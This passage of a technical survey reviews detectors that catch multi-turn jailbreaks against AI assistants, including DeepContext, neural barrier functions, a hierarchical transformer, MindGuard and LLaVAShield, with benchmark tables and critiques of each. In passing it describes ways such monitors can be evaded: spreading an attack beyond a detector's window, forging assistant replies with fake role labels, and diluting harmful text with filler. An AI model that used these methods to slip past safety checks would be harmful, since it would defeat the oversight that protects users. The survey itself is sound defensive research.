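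1. A fine-tuned BERT encoder gives each token a vector. A learned weighting favours the tokens most relevant to safety and combines the vectors into one, $e_t$, with 1,024 numbers.
2. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), the same component as in CRA-Net, merges $e_t$ with the old state to produce a new state $h_t$.
3. A linear layer $\phi$ expands the new state, and the software joins the result to $e_t$.
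4. A small neural network turns the joined vector into a probability of harm, $p_t = \sigma(\text{MLP}([\phi(h_t);\, e_t]))$.

The second step consists of four equations:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z e_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r e_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W e_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element.

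The update gate $z_t$ controls how much of the old state to replace with the candidate $\tilde h_t$. If one number in the old state is 0.8 and its candidate is −0.2, a gate of 0.1 gives a new value of 0.70 and a gate of 0.9 gives −0.10. Each number has its own gate, so the GRU can preserve one part of the state over many messages while it overwrites another.

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much the old state influences the candidate. When $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the new message, which is useful if the user has changed the subject. When $r_t$ is near 1, the candidate can reflect how the new message relates to the earlier ones, so the employee's question about checks can affect the state differently than it would at the start of a conversation.

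DeepContext has three GRU layers, each with a state of 2,048 numbers. Between messages, the application has to store only those 6,144 numbers, which take about 12 kilobytes at 16 bits each, however long the conversation is.

Joining $e_t$, the current message's vector, to the state in the third step helps the classifier detect openly harmful messages. If the update gate were small, one such message would barely change the state, and a classifier that received only the state might miss it.

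The same kind of update can run after each token instead of each turn. *PGuard* (2026) describes a safety check that runs while an assistant is writing. In one version, a GRU starts from a summary of the user's request and updates its state with every token of the reply.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. Much of this collection is private, and the datasets they name account for 169,657 of the conversations. They used a focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the model already classifies well:

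$$L = -(1 - p)^2 \log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An example with $p = 0.9$ adds 0.001 to the total and one with $p = 0.5$ adds 0.17, about 160 times as much. With the ordinary loss, the uncertain example would count only about 7 times as much.

### DeepContext's results

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations. The table shows their results, with the average processing time per turn in milliseconds in the last column. These times include network delays for the cloud services and GPT-5 nano.

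| Classifier | F1 | Recall | Precision | Mean turns to detection | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.24 | 19 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.83 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 5.03 | 125 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 5.73 | 317 |
| DeBERTa v3 Prompt Injection | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 5.27 | 4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 4.56 | 81 |
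| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.12 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 6.09 | 43 |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 5.61 | 235 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 8.00 | 77 |

DeepContext's recall and precision imply that it caught about 174 jailbreaks and raised about 28 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The same calculation gives about 3.1% for Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, which caught many fewer jailbreaks. DeepContext's precision of 0.86 was measured on a test where about one conversation in five is harmful, and would be lower where harm is rarer.

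The mean number of turns to detection is harder to compare, because each classifier's mean includes only the jailbreaks it caught. Qwen3Guard has the lowest mean, but Albrethsen and colleagues think this is because it catches mainly the obvious attacks. DeepContext caught more jailbreaks than any other classifier in the table and still had the second-lowest mean, which is better evidence of early detection. A fairer comparison would use only the jailbreaks that both classifiers caught.

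DeepContext is fast because it encodes only the newest message. Its average time was 19 milliseconds on both an A100 and a T4, a much smaller GPU, and 474 milliseconds without a GPU. The paper gives conflicting times for Granite Guardian, 125 milliseconds per turn in its latency results and 1,430 in its discussion, so DeepContext is either about 7 or about 75 times as fast.

### How much of the lead comes from memory

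Albrethsen and colleagues see the results as a victory for "state over scale", since DeepContext is much smaller than the guard models. But the guard models were also given some of the history. Their F1 scores in the main comparison match those the paper reports elsewhere for a window of the last five turns. For these models, the test therefore compares a recurrent state with a short window, and doesn't show how much better DeepContext is than a last-message classifier.

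Resetting DeepContext's state before every message and rerunning the test would isolate the effect of memory. The researchers don't report that experiment, but they do report results on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of single prompts with no history. DeepContext has an F1 of 0.98 there, compared with 0.78 for Granite Guardian. That lead of 0.20 is slightly larger than its 0.17 lead on conversations, so memory may not explain its advantage over Granite Guardian at all. Its lead over Llama Guard 4 grows from 0.12 on single prompts to 0.33 on conversations, which is more consistent with a benefit from memory. The larger gap could also mean that DeepContext's training data resembled the multi-turn test more closely.

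Some of the jailbreaks probably contain at least one overt message. Llama Prompt Guard, which looks for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, caught 60% of the jailbreaks. A detector could catch an attack with an overt message without connecting several turns.

The harmful and harmless conversations also come from different datasets. Six datasets supplied 35 jailbreaks each, and four others supplied 200 harmless conversations each, covering general chat, function calling, instruction following and help from an assistant. A detector could score well partly by recognising a dataset's style. DeepContext had an advantage here because its training data included other conversations from three of the ten datasets. Those three supplied 70 of the 210 jailbreaks and 200 of the 800 harmless conversations. The researchers kept the test conversations themselves out of training, but the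 model could still learn a dataset's style from the other conversations.

The jailbreaks are also longer, with a median of 7 turns, compared with 4 for the harmless conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues don't describe a safeguard like CRA-Net's to keep the classifier from counting turns, or a test with conversations of equal length. The shorter harmless conversations gave every classifier fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

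Two example transcripts in the paper show how DeepContext's score changes during a conversation. In one, a user asks the assistant who is authorised to change its data, then asks, "Who do you think I am?" DeepContext gives that question a score of 0.541 and blocks it. In the next message, the user claims to be an administrator. The question is harmless by itself, so the score must depend on the earlier turns. Whether the block was a good early warning or a lucky false alarm depends on how often honest users ask the same question. The paper reports some false alarms in complex function-calling conversations, where technical instructions can resemble an attack.

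The paper's equations encode only the user's messages, but the transcripts also show a score after each assistant reply. Just before the blocked question, the score rises from 0.074 to 0.436 after a reply about who has authority over the assistant. If the state also updates on replies, some of the evidence for the alarm came from the assistant.

### A state that predicts the assistant's reply

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, use the replies only during training. They count a user message and its reply as one turn. An existing encoder turns the user's message into a vector $u_k$ and the assistant's reply into a vector $z_k$. A small network $f$ updates the state, and another network $g$ tries to predict the reply:

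$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad \hat z_k = g(x_k, u_k).$$

Training reduces the distance between the predicted reply $\hat z_k$ and the real one, so the state has to retain whatever helps predict the assistant's reply. At run time, the detector needs only the user's messages.

A third network estimates how harmful the reply to the newest message will be, on a scale from 1 to 5. For training, GPT-4o gave each reply its score. The detector then calculates

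$$h(x_{k-1}, u_k) = P(\text{unsafe score}) - \max P(\text{safe score}),$$

and blocks the message if $h + \eta \ge 0$, where $\eta$ is an adjustable safety margin. Suppose that only a score of 5 counts as unsafe, and that the network gives it a probability of 40% and the other four scores 35%, 15%, 7% and 3%. Then $h$ is 0.05, and the detector blocks the message even though a safe reply is more likely than an unsafe one.

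Hu, Robey and Liu call this detector a neural barrier function, after a method in control engineering for keeping a system such as a robot within safe limits. They aim to keep the conversation in states from which no plausible next message would produce a harmful reply. Training therefore also penalises the detector for predicting harm one turn ahead during the earlier part of a conversation. On Llama 3 8B, adding this penalty reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, an automated multi-turn attack, from 24.5% to 12.0%.

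They also prove that the assistant stays safe if certain conditions hold for every possible next message, but those conditions concern the trained networks' predictions. In tests with a margin of 0.001, the detector reduced ActorAttack's success rate against GPT-4o from 60.0% to 3.5%, and that of Crescendo, the automated escalation method, from 56.5% to 26.0%.

The margin also had a large effect on harmless use. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Llama 3 8B scored 66.0% without the detector, 64.5% with a margin of zero and 46.7% with a margin of 0.001. If the detector blocked easy and hard questions equally often, it blocked about 29% of them at the larger margin. The researchers attribute the drop to general-knowledge questions without context, which are unlike anything in the training data. Such a small margin can matter because some scores are very close to zero. In one conversation,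 the detector allows messages with scores of −0.0010 and −0.0011 and blocks one with a score of 0.0002.

*TRACE* later compared its defence with the neural barrier function. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
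| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |

*TRACE* concludes that the detector handles some styles of attack but not others. Familiarity with an attack probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Hu, Robey and Liu's training data included Crescendo, which still succeeded 60.0% of the time, but not ICON, which the detector stopped almost entirely. A developer who tested the detector only on ICON and ActorAttack would greatly overestimate its protection.

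### Zscaler's hierarchical transformer

Hu and colleagues at Zscaler use a two-level detector. One level encodes each turn separately, and the other relates the turns to each other instead of compressing the conversation into a single running state.

At the first level, a 12-layer multilingual encoder processes one turn at a time, with a marker for whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The encoder produces a 768-dimensional summary vector $s_t$ for the turn and a vector for each token in the turn.

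The second level puts the summary vectors in order and adds one more at the front, $s_0$, to represent the conversation as a whole. It also adds learned vectors for each turn's position and speaker. Self-attention then lets each summary draw on all the others. For the summary at position $i$, the standard calculation gives the summary at position $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

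where the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned transformations of the two summaries and $d$ is their length. The result for position $i$ is a weighted sum of information from every position. If three positions have exponents of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. When a user writes "write that out as a list", self-attention can give most of the weight to the turn that explains what "that" is.

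A summary of a long turn may lose the name of a substance or person, so after self-attention, each layer applies cross-attention, in which the summaries draw on the token vectors of every turn. The second level can then use an individual word from turn 3 when it interprets turn 9. Finally, the detector combines the conversation vector with a weighted average of the turns and converts the result into a probability.

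Encoding turns separately saves a lot of computation because, in ordinary self-attention, every token attends to every other token in the text. For 24 turns of 256 tokens each, joining the turns into one text requires $6{,}144^2$, or about 37.7 million, token pairs per layer. Encoding them separately requires $24 \times 256^2$, or about 1.6 million. At the second level, self-attention adds 625 pairs per layer and cross-attention adds 153,600. The paper gives no running times, so it doesn't show how much faster the detector is in practice.

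Zscaler's researchers tested it on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. The table compares it with two general language models.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical transformer | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

The Llama result is a weak baseline because Llama was given at most four turns, while the transformer could take up to 24. The result doesn't show how well Llama would do with the full conversation joined into one text, which is the approach the hierarchical design is meant to improve on.

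Zscaler's detector also had the advantage of training on 98,626 conversations similar to those in the test set. Four collections of ordinary chats supplied harmless conversations for both training and testing, and both sets cover many of the same attack strategies. Among other checks, the researchers removed test conversations that matched a training conversation exactly or shared its opening or final user message, but these checks don't remove reworded versions. The researchers also generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test jailbreaks themselves, while most of the harmless conversations came from existing collections. As with DeepContext, a detector could therefore benefit from recognising a conversation's source.

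The false-positive rate of 2.8% corresponds to about 230 harmless conversations, but the paper doesn't identify them. The researchers generated 1,246 of the harmless conversations to resemble attacks or cover topics such as security testing. If all the false alarms were in that group, its false-positive rate would be about 19%. A developer whose users often discuss security would need the actual rate for that group more than the average.

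Every result also comes from a single verdict on each complete conversation, without the assistant's final reply. The researchers define a way to measure early detection but report no measurements. In real use, the detector would give a verdict after every user message, so its false-positive rate per conversation could be higher. Some jailbreaks may have become easier to recognise by the end because an earlier reply contained harmful content.

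### Removing parts of the transformer

To find out what each part contributes, Zscaler's researchers trained versions of the detector without self-attention, without cross-attention, and without either. The version without either averages the turns' summary vectors (mean pooling) and passes the result to a linear classifier.

| Version | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.987 | 92.1% | 2.8% |
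| Self-attention only | 0.980 | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 0.967 | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Mean pooling | 0.960 | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Removing self-attention lowers recall by almost 14 percentage points. Removing cross-attention barely changes recall but nearly doubles the false-positive rate, adding about 185 false alarms. The researchers suggest that self-attention responds to the structure of a conversation, so it can misclassify a harmless series of increasingly detailed instructions as an attack. The individual words help the full model distinguish the two.

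Mean pooling averages the turn representations and ignores their order, but it still has an AUROC of 0.960. This means that it scores a randomly chosen jailbreak from this set above a randomly chosen harmless conversation about 96% of the time.

The full model's higher recall isn't all due to trajectory information. In 729 of the test jailbreaks, one adversarial message appears in an otherwise harmless conversation. Mean pooling dilutes that message, while attention can concentrate on it. Attention could help by finding one revealing turn or by relating several turns, and the comparison doesn't separate these two benefits. A version that used the highest score from any individual turn would help separate them, but the researchers didn't include one.

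The number of layers at the second level matters much less. Recall is 90.3% with one layer, 89.8% with three, 92.1% with four and 91.5% with five. The researchers interpret the four-layer result as evidence that detecting subtle escalation takes several layers of reasoning. The drop at three layers suggests that some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

The researchers also examined the model's attention in 500 jailbreaks and 500 harmless conversations. The conversation vector gave later turns more weight in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, with a ratio of about 16 to 1 for cross-attention at turn 21. The researchers believe the model has learned to detect escalation. Unequal conversation lengths could produce the same pattern, since a conversation that ends at turn 8 has no turn 21. They required at least four turns per conversation but don't mention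 matching the lengths.

### What each design loses

DeepContext's state can in principle carry information from any earlier message, but each update may overwrite some of it. If the update gate for one number in the state stayed at 0.1, $0.9^n$ of the old value would remain after $n$ updates, or 35% after 10 messages and 12% after 20. Training can keep the gate closer to zero for important information, but the GRU must keep or overwrite information before later messages make its importance clear.

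In the earlier example of two substances that are dangerous only together, the user might name them 20 turns apart. When DeepContext processes the second name, it can use only what its state retains of the first. Zscaler's transformer still has the token vectors for both names and can compare them directly.

If the names are 30 turns apart, the transformer can't make that comparison, because it reads only the 24 most recent turns, or about 12 user messages when users and assistants alternate. The longest test conversation has 102 turns, and the detector discards the first 78. DeepContext has no such cutoff, so it might still detect the combination if the GRU preserved enough information about the first substance.

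The transformer also discards everything after the first 256 tokens of a turn. Conversations in the test average about 1,960 tokens and 9.3 turns, or roughly 210 tokens per turn. Assistant replies are often longer than user messages, so the detector probably cut many of them short. It would also miss a harmful request at the end of a long pasted document.

The transformer's encoder processes each turn independently, so a developer could save the turn encodings and reuse them when the next message arrives. Saving the token vectors for 24 full turns would take about 4.7 million numbers, or 9.4 megabytes at 16 bits each, which is 768 times the size of DeepContext's state. The version with self-attention alone would need only the turn summaries, about 37 kilobytes, but it had nearly twice the false-positive rate.

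| | DeepContext | Neural barrier function | Hierarchical transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps from earlier turns | a state of 6,144 numbers | a state of 768 numbers | a summary and up to 256 token vectors per turn |
| What it loses | details that later updates overwrite | details that later updates overwrite | turns before the last 24 and text after 256 tokens |
| Whether it uses the assistant's replies | unclear | only in training | yes, up to the newest user message |

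Neither DeepContext's developers nor Zscaler's tested the other's design. DeepContext's F1 of 0.84 and the transformer's 0.94 were measured on different conversations, so they don't show whether a recurrent state or attention over turns works better. A fair test would use the same encoder and training data for both designs, and conversations in which the relevant messages are different distances apart.

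The designs also differ in the earlier case where two users send identical messages and the assistant refuses one but helps the other. The neural barrier function gives both conversations the same score because it doesn't take the replies as input at run time. It was trained to predict replies using conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its state may be misleading when another assistant refuses a request that GPT-3.5 Turbo would have answered. Zscaler's transformer takes the replies as input, so it can distinguish the two users, although forged replies could mislead it.

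## Guard models that read the transcript

A vector or a recurrent state summarises earlier turns before anyone knows which details will matter. A guard model can avoid this by reading the conversation's text. This needs no new architecture, because a guard model is a language model and a transcript is a longer prompt. But the developer has to decide how to format the transcript, how much of it to include, and which part the verdict should cover.

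### From a list of messages to a prompt

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so software must first turn the list of messages into text. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, publish the full prompt for a guard model that checks mental health chats. It has four parts:

1. the task, which is to decide whether the last user message is safe
2. the policy, with a description of each unsafe category
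3. the conversation, between markers that show where it begins and ends
4. a closing instruction, which repeats that the verdict is for the last user message only and sets the output format.

The closing instruction is useful because a language model that has just read a transcript full of questions and requests may respond to them instead of judging the transcript. The transcript may also contain text that the user wrote to influence the classifier. When Albrethsen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano as a classifier in their DeepContext tests, they ended the prompt with "override protection", their term for an instruction to give a verdict whatever the transcript contains, and not to answer questions or adopt personas from it.

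Role markers show the guard model who wrote each message. If the software just puts a speaker's name before each message, a user can type the same label inside a message and make part of it look like the assistant's reply. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses JSON, which stores each turn's role and content in separate fields. A program reading JSON can always find where a message ends, but a language model reads the whole structure as tokens. It could still mistake a forged reply for a real one, though the forgery should be less convincing.

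Long conversations may not fit in a guard model's input. Software that shortens the prompt has to remove earlier turns, because cutting from the end would remove the newest message and the closing instruction. Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, enough for 16 turns of 256 tokens if the policy took no space. Even if the model accepts longer inputs, this training did not include any.

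### MindGuard: one message, judged in context

MindGuard classifies each user message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. Context matters because people in therapy often talk about death, violence or past crises without being in danger. A message about an old suicide attempt may be safe or urgent depending on the rest of the conversation.

Farinhas and colleagues, most of whom work at the healthcare company Sword Health, built a test set with licensed clinical psychologists. Ten psychologists played patients in conversations with an AI therapist. Three others labelled each user message after reading everything before it, but before seeing the assistant's reply. The final set has 67 conversations and 1,134 user messages, of which 42 are unsafe. The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages, but agreement would be high even by chance because 96.3% of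 messages are safe. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The table shows results for three guard models with 8 billion parameters. Farinhas and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard to make MindGuard. The Qwen3Guard figures use its stricter setting.

| Guard model | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard | 0.982 | 3.1% |
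| Llama Guard 3 | 0.970 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.953 | 15.0% |

Every classifier judged user messages with the history as context, so the comparison shows the value of specialised training but doesn't measure how much the history helped. With only 42 unsafe messages, each one changes recall by 2.4 percentage points.

Without an adjusted threshold, MindGuard caught 37 of the 42 unsafe messages and flagged 32 safe ones, so nearly half of its alarms were false. Llama Guard caught 21 and flagged 11 safe ones. False alarms do less damage here than in a system that blocks messages, because in the researchers' simulations an alarm sent the assistant an instruction to respond to the risk, and the conversation continued. With one assistant, GLM-4.6, the smaller MindGuard model reduced the share of simulated crises that got no immediate safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%.

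A guard model that judges each message can also change its verdict back to "safe" later in the conversation, which a single label for the whole conversation can't record. For the training data, a language model labelled 5,812 user messages from generated conversations and was instructed to mark a message safe if the user had withdrawn a threat or calmed down.

To get better labels, Farinhas and colleagues deliberately gave the labelling model all the user's messages at once, including those sent after the message being labelled. Some labels may therefore depend on something the user revealed only later, which MindGuard doesn't have when it classifies the message. Training on such labels could help MindGuard detect early warning signs, or it could make it flag messages without enough evidence.

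### LLaVAShield: separate verdicts for the user and the assistant

LLaVAShield judges whole conversations that contain both text and images. Given a list of policies and a transcript, it gives the user and the assistant each a safety rating, a list of the policies they violated, and an explanation of the rating. If a user makes a series of harmful requests and the assistant refuses them all, the correct ratings are "unsafe" for the user and "safe" for the assistant. A classifier that rates the exchange as a whole would have to combine these into one label.

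To teach the model this difference, Huang, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite some harmful replies into acceptable ones. They changed the assistant's label to "safe" and left the user's requests in place. They also removed one speaker's side from some training conversations so the model would learn to judge either side alone. An input-side check could use only the user's rating, but their tests cover complete dialogues, including the assistant's final reply.

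On 330 test dialogues, LLaVAShield's F1 was 0.957 for rating the user and 0.922 for rating the assistant. GPT-5 mini reached 0.755 and 0.779, and Llama Guard 4 reached 0.142 and 0.282. Based on the recall figures, LLaVAShield identified 156 of 170 unsafe users and Llama Guard 4 identified 13. Part of that gap may be because Llama Guard's template has it judge the last message, while the labels cover the whole dialogue.

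The high scores are also partly due to easy harmless examples. The unsafe dialogues came from the researchers' own automated attacks, while the safe ones came mainly from an existing collection of ordinary image conversations. Most of the models compared raised no false alarms on the user's side, including weak ones that caught almost nothing. A test with more safe dialogues that are easily mistaken for unsafe ones would better measure how often LLaVAShield wrongly flags honest users. On VLGuard, a separate benchmark that includes safe inputs, its precision was 83.6%.

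In a smaller but more demanding test, the researchers took 50 dialogues that both LLaVAShield and GPT-5 mini had correctly flagged, then removed the violated policies from the prompt, which made "safe" the correct answer. LLaVAShield changed all its ratings to "safe", but GPT-5 mini still flagged 30% of the users and 34% of the assistants.

The explanations made little difference to accuracy. Without them, the F1 was 0.951 for users and 0.939 for assistants. A developer who needs a fast verdict could leave them out, although a reviewer may find them useful.

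### Lakera: new alarms only for new content

Lakera applies the distinction between reading and judging to every step of an AI agent's work. Suppose a customer asks about an order, and the assistant prepares to export customer records to an outside address. One of Lakera's detectors compares this action with the customer's request, which appears only in the history. It flags the export and reports the position of the offending message in the transcript, so the application can stop that step before it runs.

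The rule has an exception for tool definitions, which tell an assistant what tools it can use. If the developer's policy includes checking these definitions, the service checks them on every call. A malicious instruction hidden in a definition could influence the assistant whenever the tool is available, so a definition never becomes old content as a message does.

Lakera gives an example of a detector that uses earlier messages, but that detector checks the assistant's actions. A detector for user messages might still judge each message by its wording alone, and so miss a request that the user has split across several messages.

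### The cost of rereading

Rereading the transcript costs more with every turn. If a guard model did so after each of 24 turns of 256 tokens, it would process

$$256\,(1 + 2 + \dots + 24) = 76{,}800$$

tokens, which is 12.5 times the 6,144 needed to encode each turn once. If it ran only on the user's 12 messages, it would process 36,864 tokens. Every check also includes the policy and instructions.

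The attention calculation grows faster than the number of tokens because, in most guard models, each token attends to itself and every token before it. Reading all 24 turns once involves about 18.9 million token pairs per layer, while rereading the transcript so far after every turn involves about 161 million.

Software can avoid repeating much of this work. A token's internal vectors depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay the same when more text follows. With prefix caching, the software saves the keys and values that attention uses and reuses them when the next prompt begins with the same tokens. This suits MindGuard's prompt because the task, the policy and the earlier turns come first. When the user sends a new message, the guard model has to process only the assistant's latest reply, the new message and the closing instruction. Excluding the instructions and policy, the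 total processed over the conversation falls back to about 6,144 tokens.

The new tokens still have to attend to everything in the cache, so each check gets somewhat slower as the conversation grows. In several situations, caching helps much less or not at all:

- **The window moves.** When the oldest turn drops out, all the later tokens follow a different text, so the software must recompute the whole window.
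- **The application edits earlier text.** If it masks a phone number or updates a date, everything after the change needs recomputing.
- **The classifier reads in both directions.** In encoders like the one in Prompt Guard, a token's vector also depends on later tokens, so a new message changes all of them.
- **The cache is gone.** The next message may reach a different server, or the first server may have needed the memory for another conversation.

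In the first case, with turns of 256 tokens, checking a moving ten-turn window means processing 2,560 tokens each time, compared with about 512 for a fully cached transcript. Rereading a long transcript from scratch takes more tokens than either.

Caching reduces computation but requires more storage. At 16 bits per number, Llama Guard 3 8B's cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 0.8 gigabytes for 6,144 tokens, while DeepContext's recurrent state takes about 12 kilobytes. The guard model can't reuse the assistant's cache because the two models have different parameters and so produce different vectors for the same text.

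Albrethsen and colleagues call rereading the conversation "fundamentally unscalable" for real-time use. In their own tests, though, Llama Guard 4 took only 43 milliseconds per turn and Qwen3Guard took 64. Most of their test conversations were short, and scaling would be a bigger concern for a company with very long conversations or millions of users.

### Whether a long history dilutes the signal

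Albrethsen and colleagues also argue that a longer transcript can make a guard model less accurate, because harmless text dilutes the signs of an attack. They ran four language models on their 1,010 test conversations, once with the full context and once with only the last five turns. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model | Full context | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |
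| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |

None of the models did better with the full context. Llama Guard and GPT-5 nano did substantially worse, but Granite Guardian's 0.02 drop could easily be chance in a test with 210 jailbreaks.

The comparison is also narrower than it appears, because the two conditions differ only after the fifth turn. Until then, a five-turn window contains the whole conversation. At least half of the harmless conversations had four turns or fewer, so the window removed nothing from them. The differences must come from the longer conversations, which were more often jailbreaks.

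F1 alone doesn't show what went wrong in those conversations. The models may have missed more jailbreaks, as expected from dilution, or they may have raised more false alarms because a long transcript contains more suspicious words. A single threshold could also suit short inputs better than long ones.

*LongGuard* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring how well 15 guard models recognise harmful text as the amount of harmless filler around it grows. The table shows recall for four of them at different total lengths.

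| Guard model | 250 tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron Guard v3 8B | 78.1% | 69.1% | 36.9% | 14.1% | 16.9% |
| Nemotron Guard v2 8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |

WildGuard becomes almost useless by 4,000 tokens, about the length of 16 turns of 256 tokens. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard loses little performance at that length. Dilution is therefore a serious problem for some guard models, but not an inevitable result of reading a long text.

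*LongGuard* attributes the loss of recall on longer inputs partly to length itself and partly to the harmful text making up a smaller share of the input. It separates the two causes by comparing inputs padded with harmless filler to inputs padded with repetitions of the harmful text, which add length without shrinking the harmful share. At 32,000 tokens, WildGuard also often failed to give a usable verdict, because about 40% of its outputs were invalid.

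The filler test is also a worst case for including the conversation history, because the added text contains no evidence and can only distract a guard model. In a multi-turn jailbreak, earlier turns may contain the evidence needed to recognise the last message as harmful. Whether that evidence outweighs the distraction depends on the detector. Reading earlier messages helped the detector built by Qiu and Li, for example, but hurt the one that Sheta and colleagues tested on Llama.

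Guard models may perform badly on long transcripts more because they had little training on them than because of the length itself. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on full conversations and tested them on SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks averaging about 3,100 tokens. One of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3, caught 99.0%. It is probably the same model whose recall in *LongGuard* was 36.9% at 4,000 tokens without this training. However, the tests used different attacks, and Kim gives no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, so a tendency to flag everything could explain part of the difference.

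### What a window misses

A window limits both computation and dilution, but it removes old turns even when they matter. A classifier can't connect two turns that are too far apart to fit in the window together, and the 24-turn limit of Zscaler's transformer has the same problem. Albrethsen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by spreading an attack over more turns than the window holds, and that a window length that works for one attack may fail for another. Their jailbreaks had a median length of 7 turns, so most would fit in a fairly short window, but the longest had 49.

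Users can also push a harmful purpose out of the window without meaning to, by stating it in the first message and then asking a long series of ordinary questions. A developer could always include the first user message along with the most recent turns, but this would not help if the user first mentions the purpose in the middle of the conversation.

By default, the jailbreak check in OpenAI's guardrails library, a set of checks that developers can add to their applications, reads only the most recent part of a conversation. *Jailbreak Detection*, the official documentation for the Python version, gives a default maximum of 10 turns, and a setting of 1 limits the check to a single turn. The JavaScript documentation also gives a limit of the last 10 turns. If each message counts as one turn, that is about five user messages and five replies.

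The JavaScript version gives the classifier the recent conversation and the latest input in separate fields. This marks which message is new and still lets the model look for escalation across turns. In both versions, the check covers only attempts to get around the assistant's rules. OpenAI recommends a separate moderation check for harmful requests that don't use such tactics.

OpenAI tested the check on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.999, and the smaller default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had 0.928. The default model's recall was zero when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%. This can happen when a model gives more than 1% of harmless conversations the same top confidence score, because any threshold low enough to flag a jailbreak also flags all of those conversations.

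At a recall of 90%, the default model's precision was 96.8%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3%. At a recall of 95%, precision fell to 50%, the same as it would be if the model flagged every conversation. A developer who wanted 95% recall from this model would therefore have had no useful threshold.

These results don't show whether ten turns is a good window. GPT-4.1 wrote all the harmless conversations by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, so they all fit within the window. The jailbreaks came from other datasets, so a model could have told the two groups apart by style. The check is also slow compared with a small classifier, with a median time of 1.5 seconds for GPT-4.1 mini and 3.0 seconds for GPT-4.1.

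The application can also remove evidence that would still fit in the window. In its quickstart guide, OpenAI advises developers to add a message to the history only after it passes the checks. This keeps blocked text away from the assistant, but a classifier that reads the same history won't receive the user's earlier blocked requests either. The developer could avoid this by keeping a separate record of blocked messages for the classifier.

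### Defensive M2S: only the user's messages, as a list

Another way to shorten a transcript is to drop one speaker. Defensive M2S (multi-turn to single-turn) discards the assistant's replies and combines all the user's messages into one, which the guard model then judges. A verdict on "the last message" therefore covers every user turn.

Kim tried three formats: a list with hyphens, a numbered list, and Python-like code that stores each message under a name. The training set had 779 conversations with an average of 10.6 user messages, about half of them harmful. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on each format and on full conversations for comparison. The table shows average recall on SafeDialBench over three training runs.

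| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

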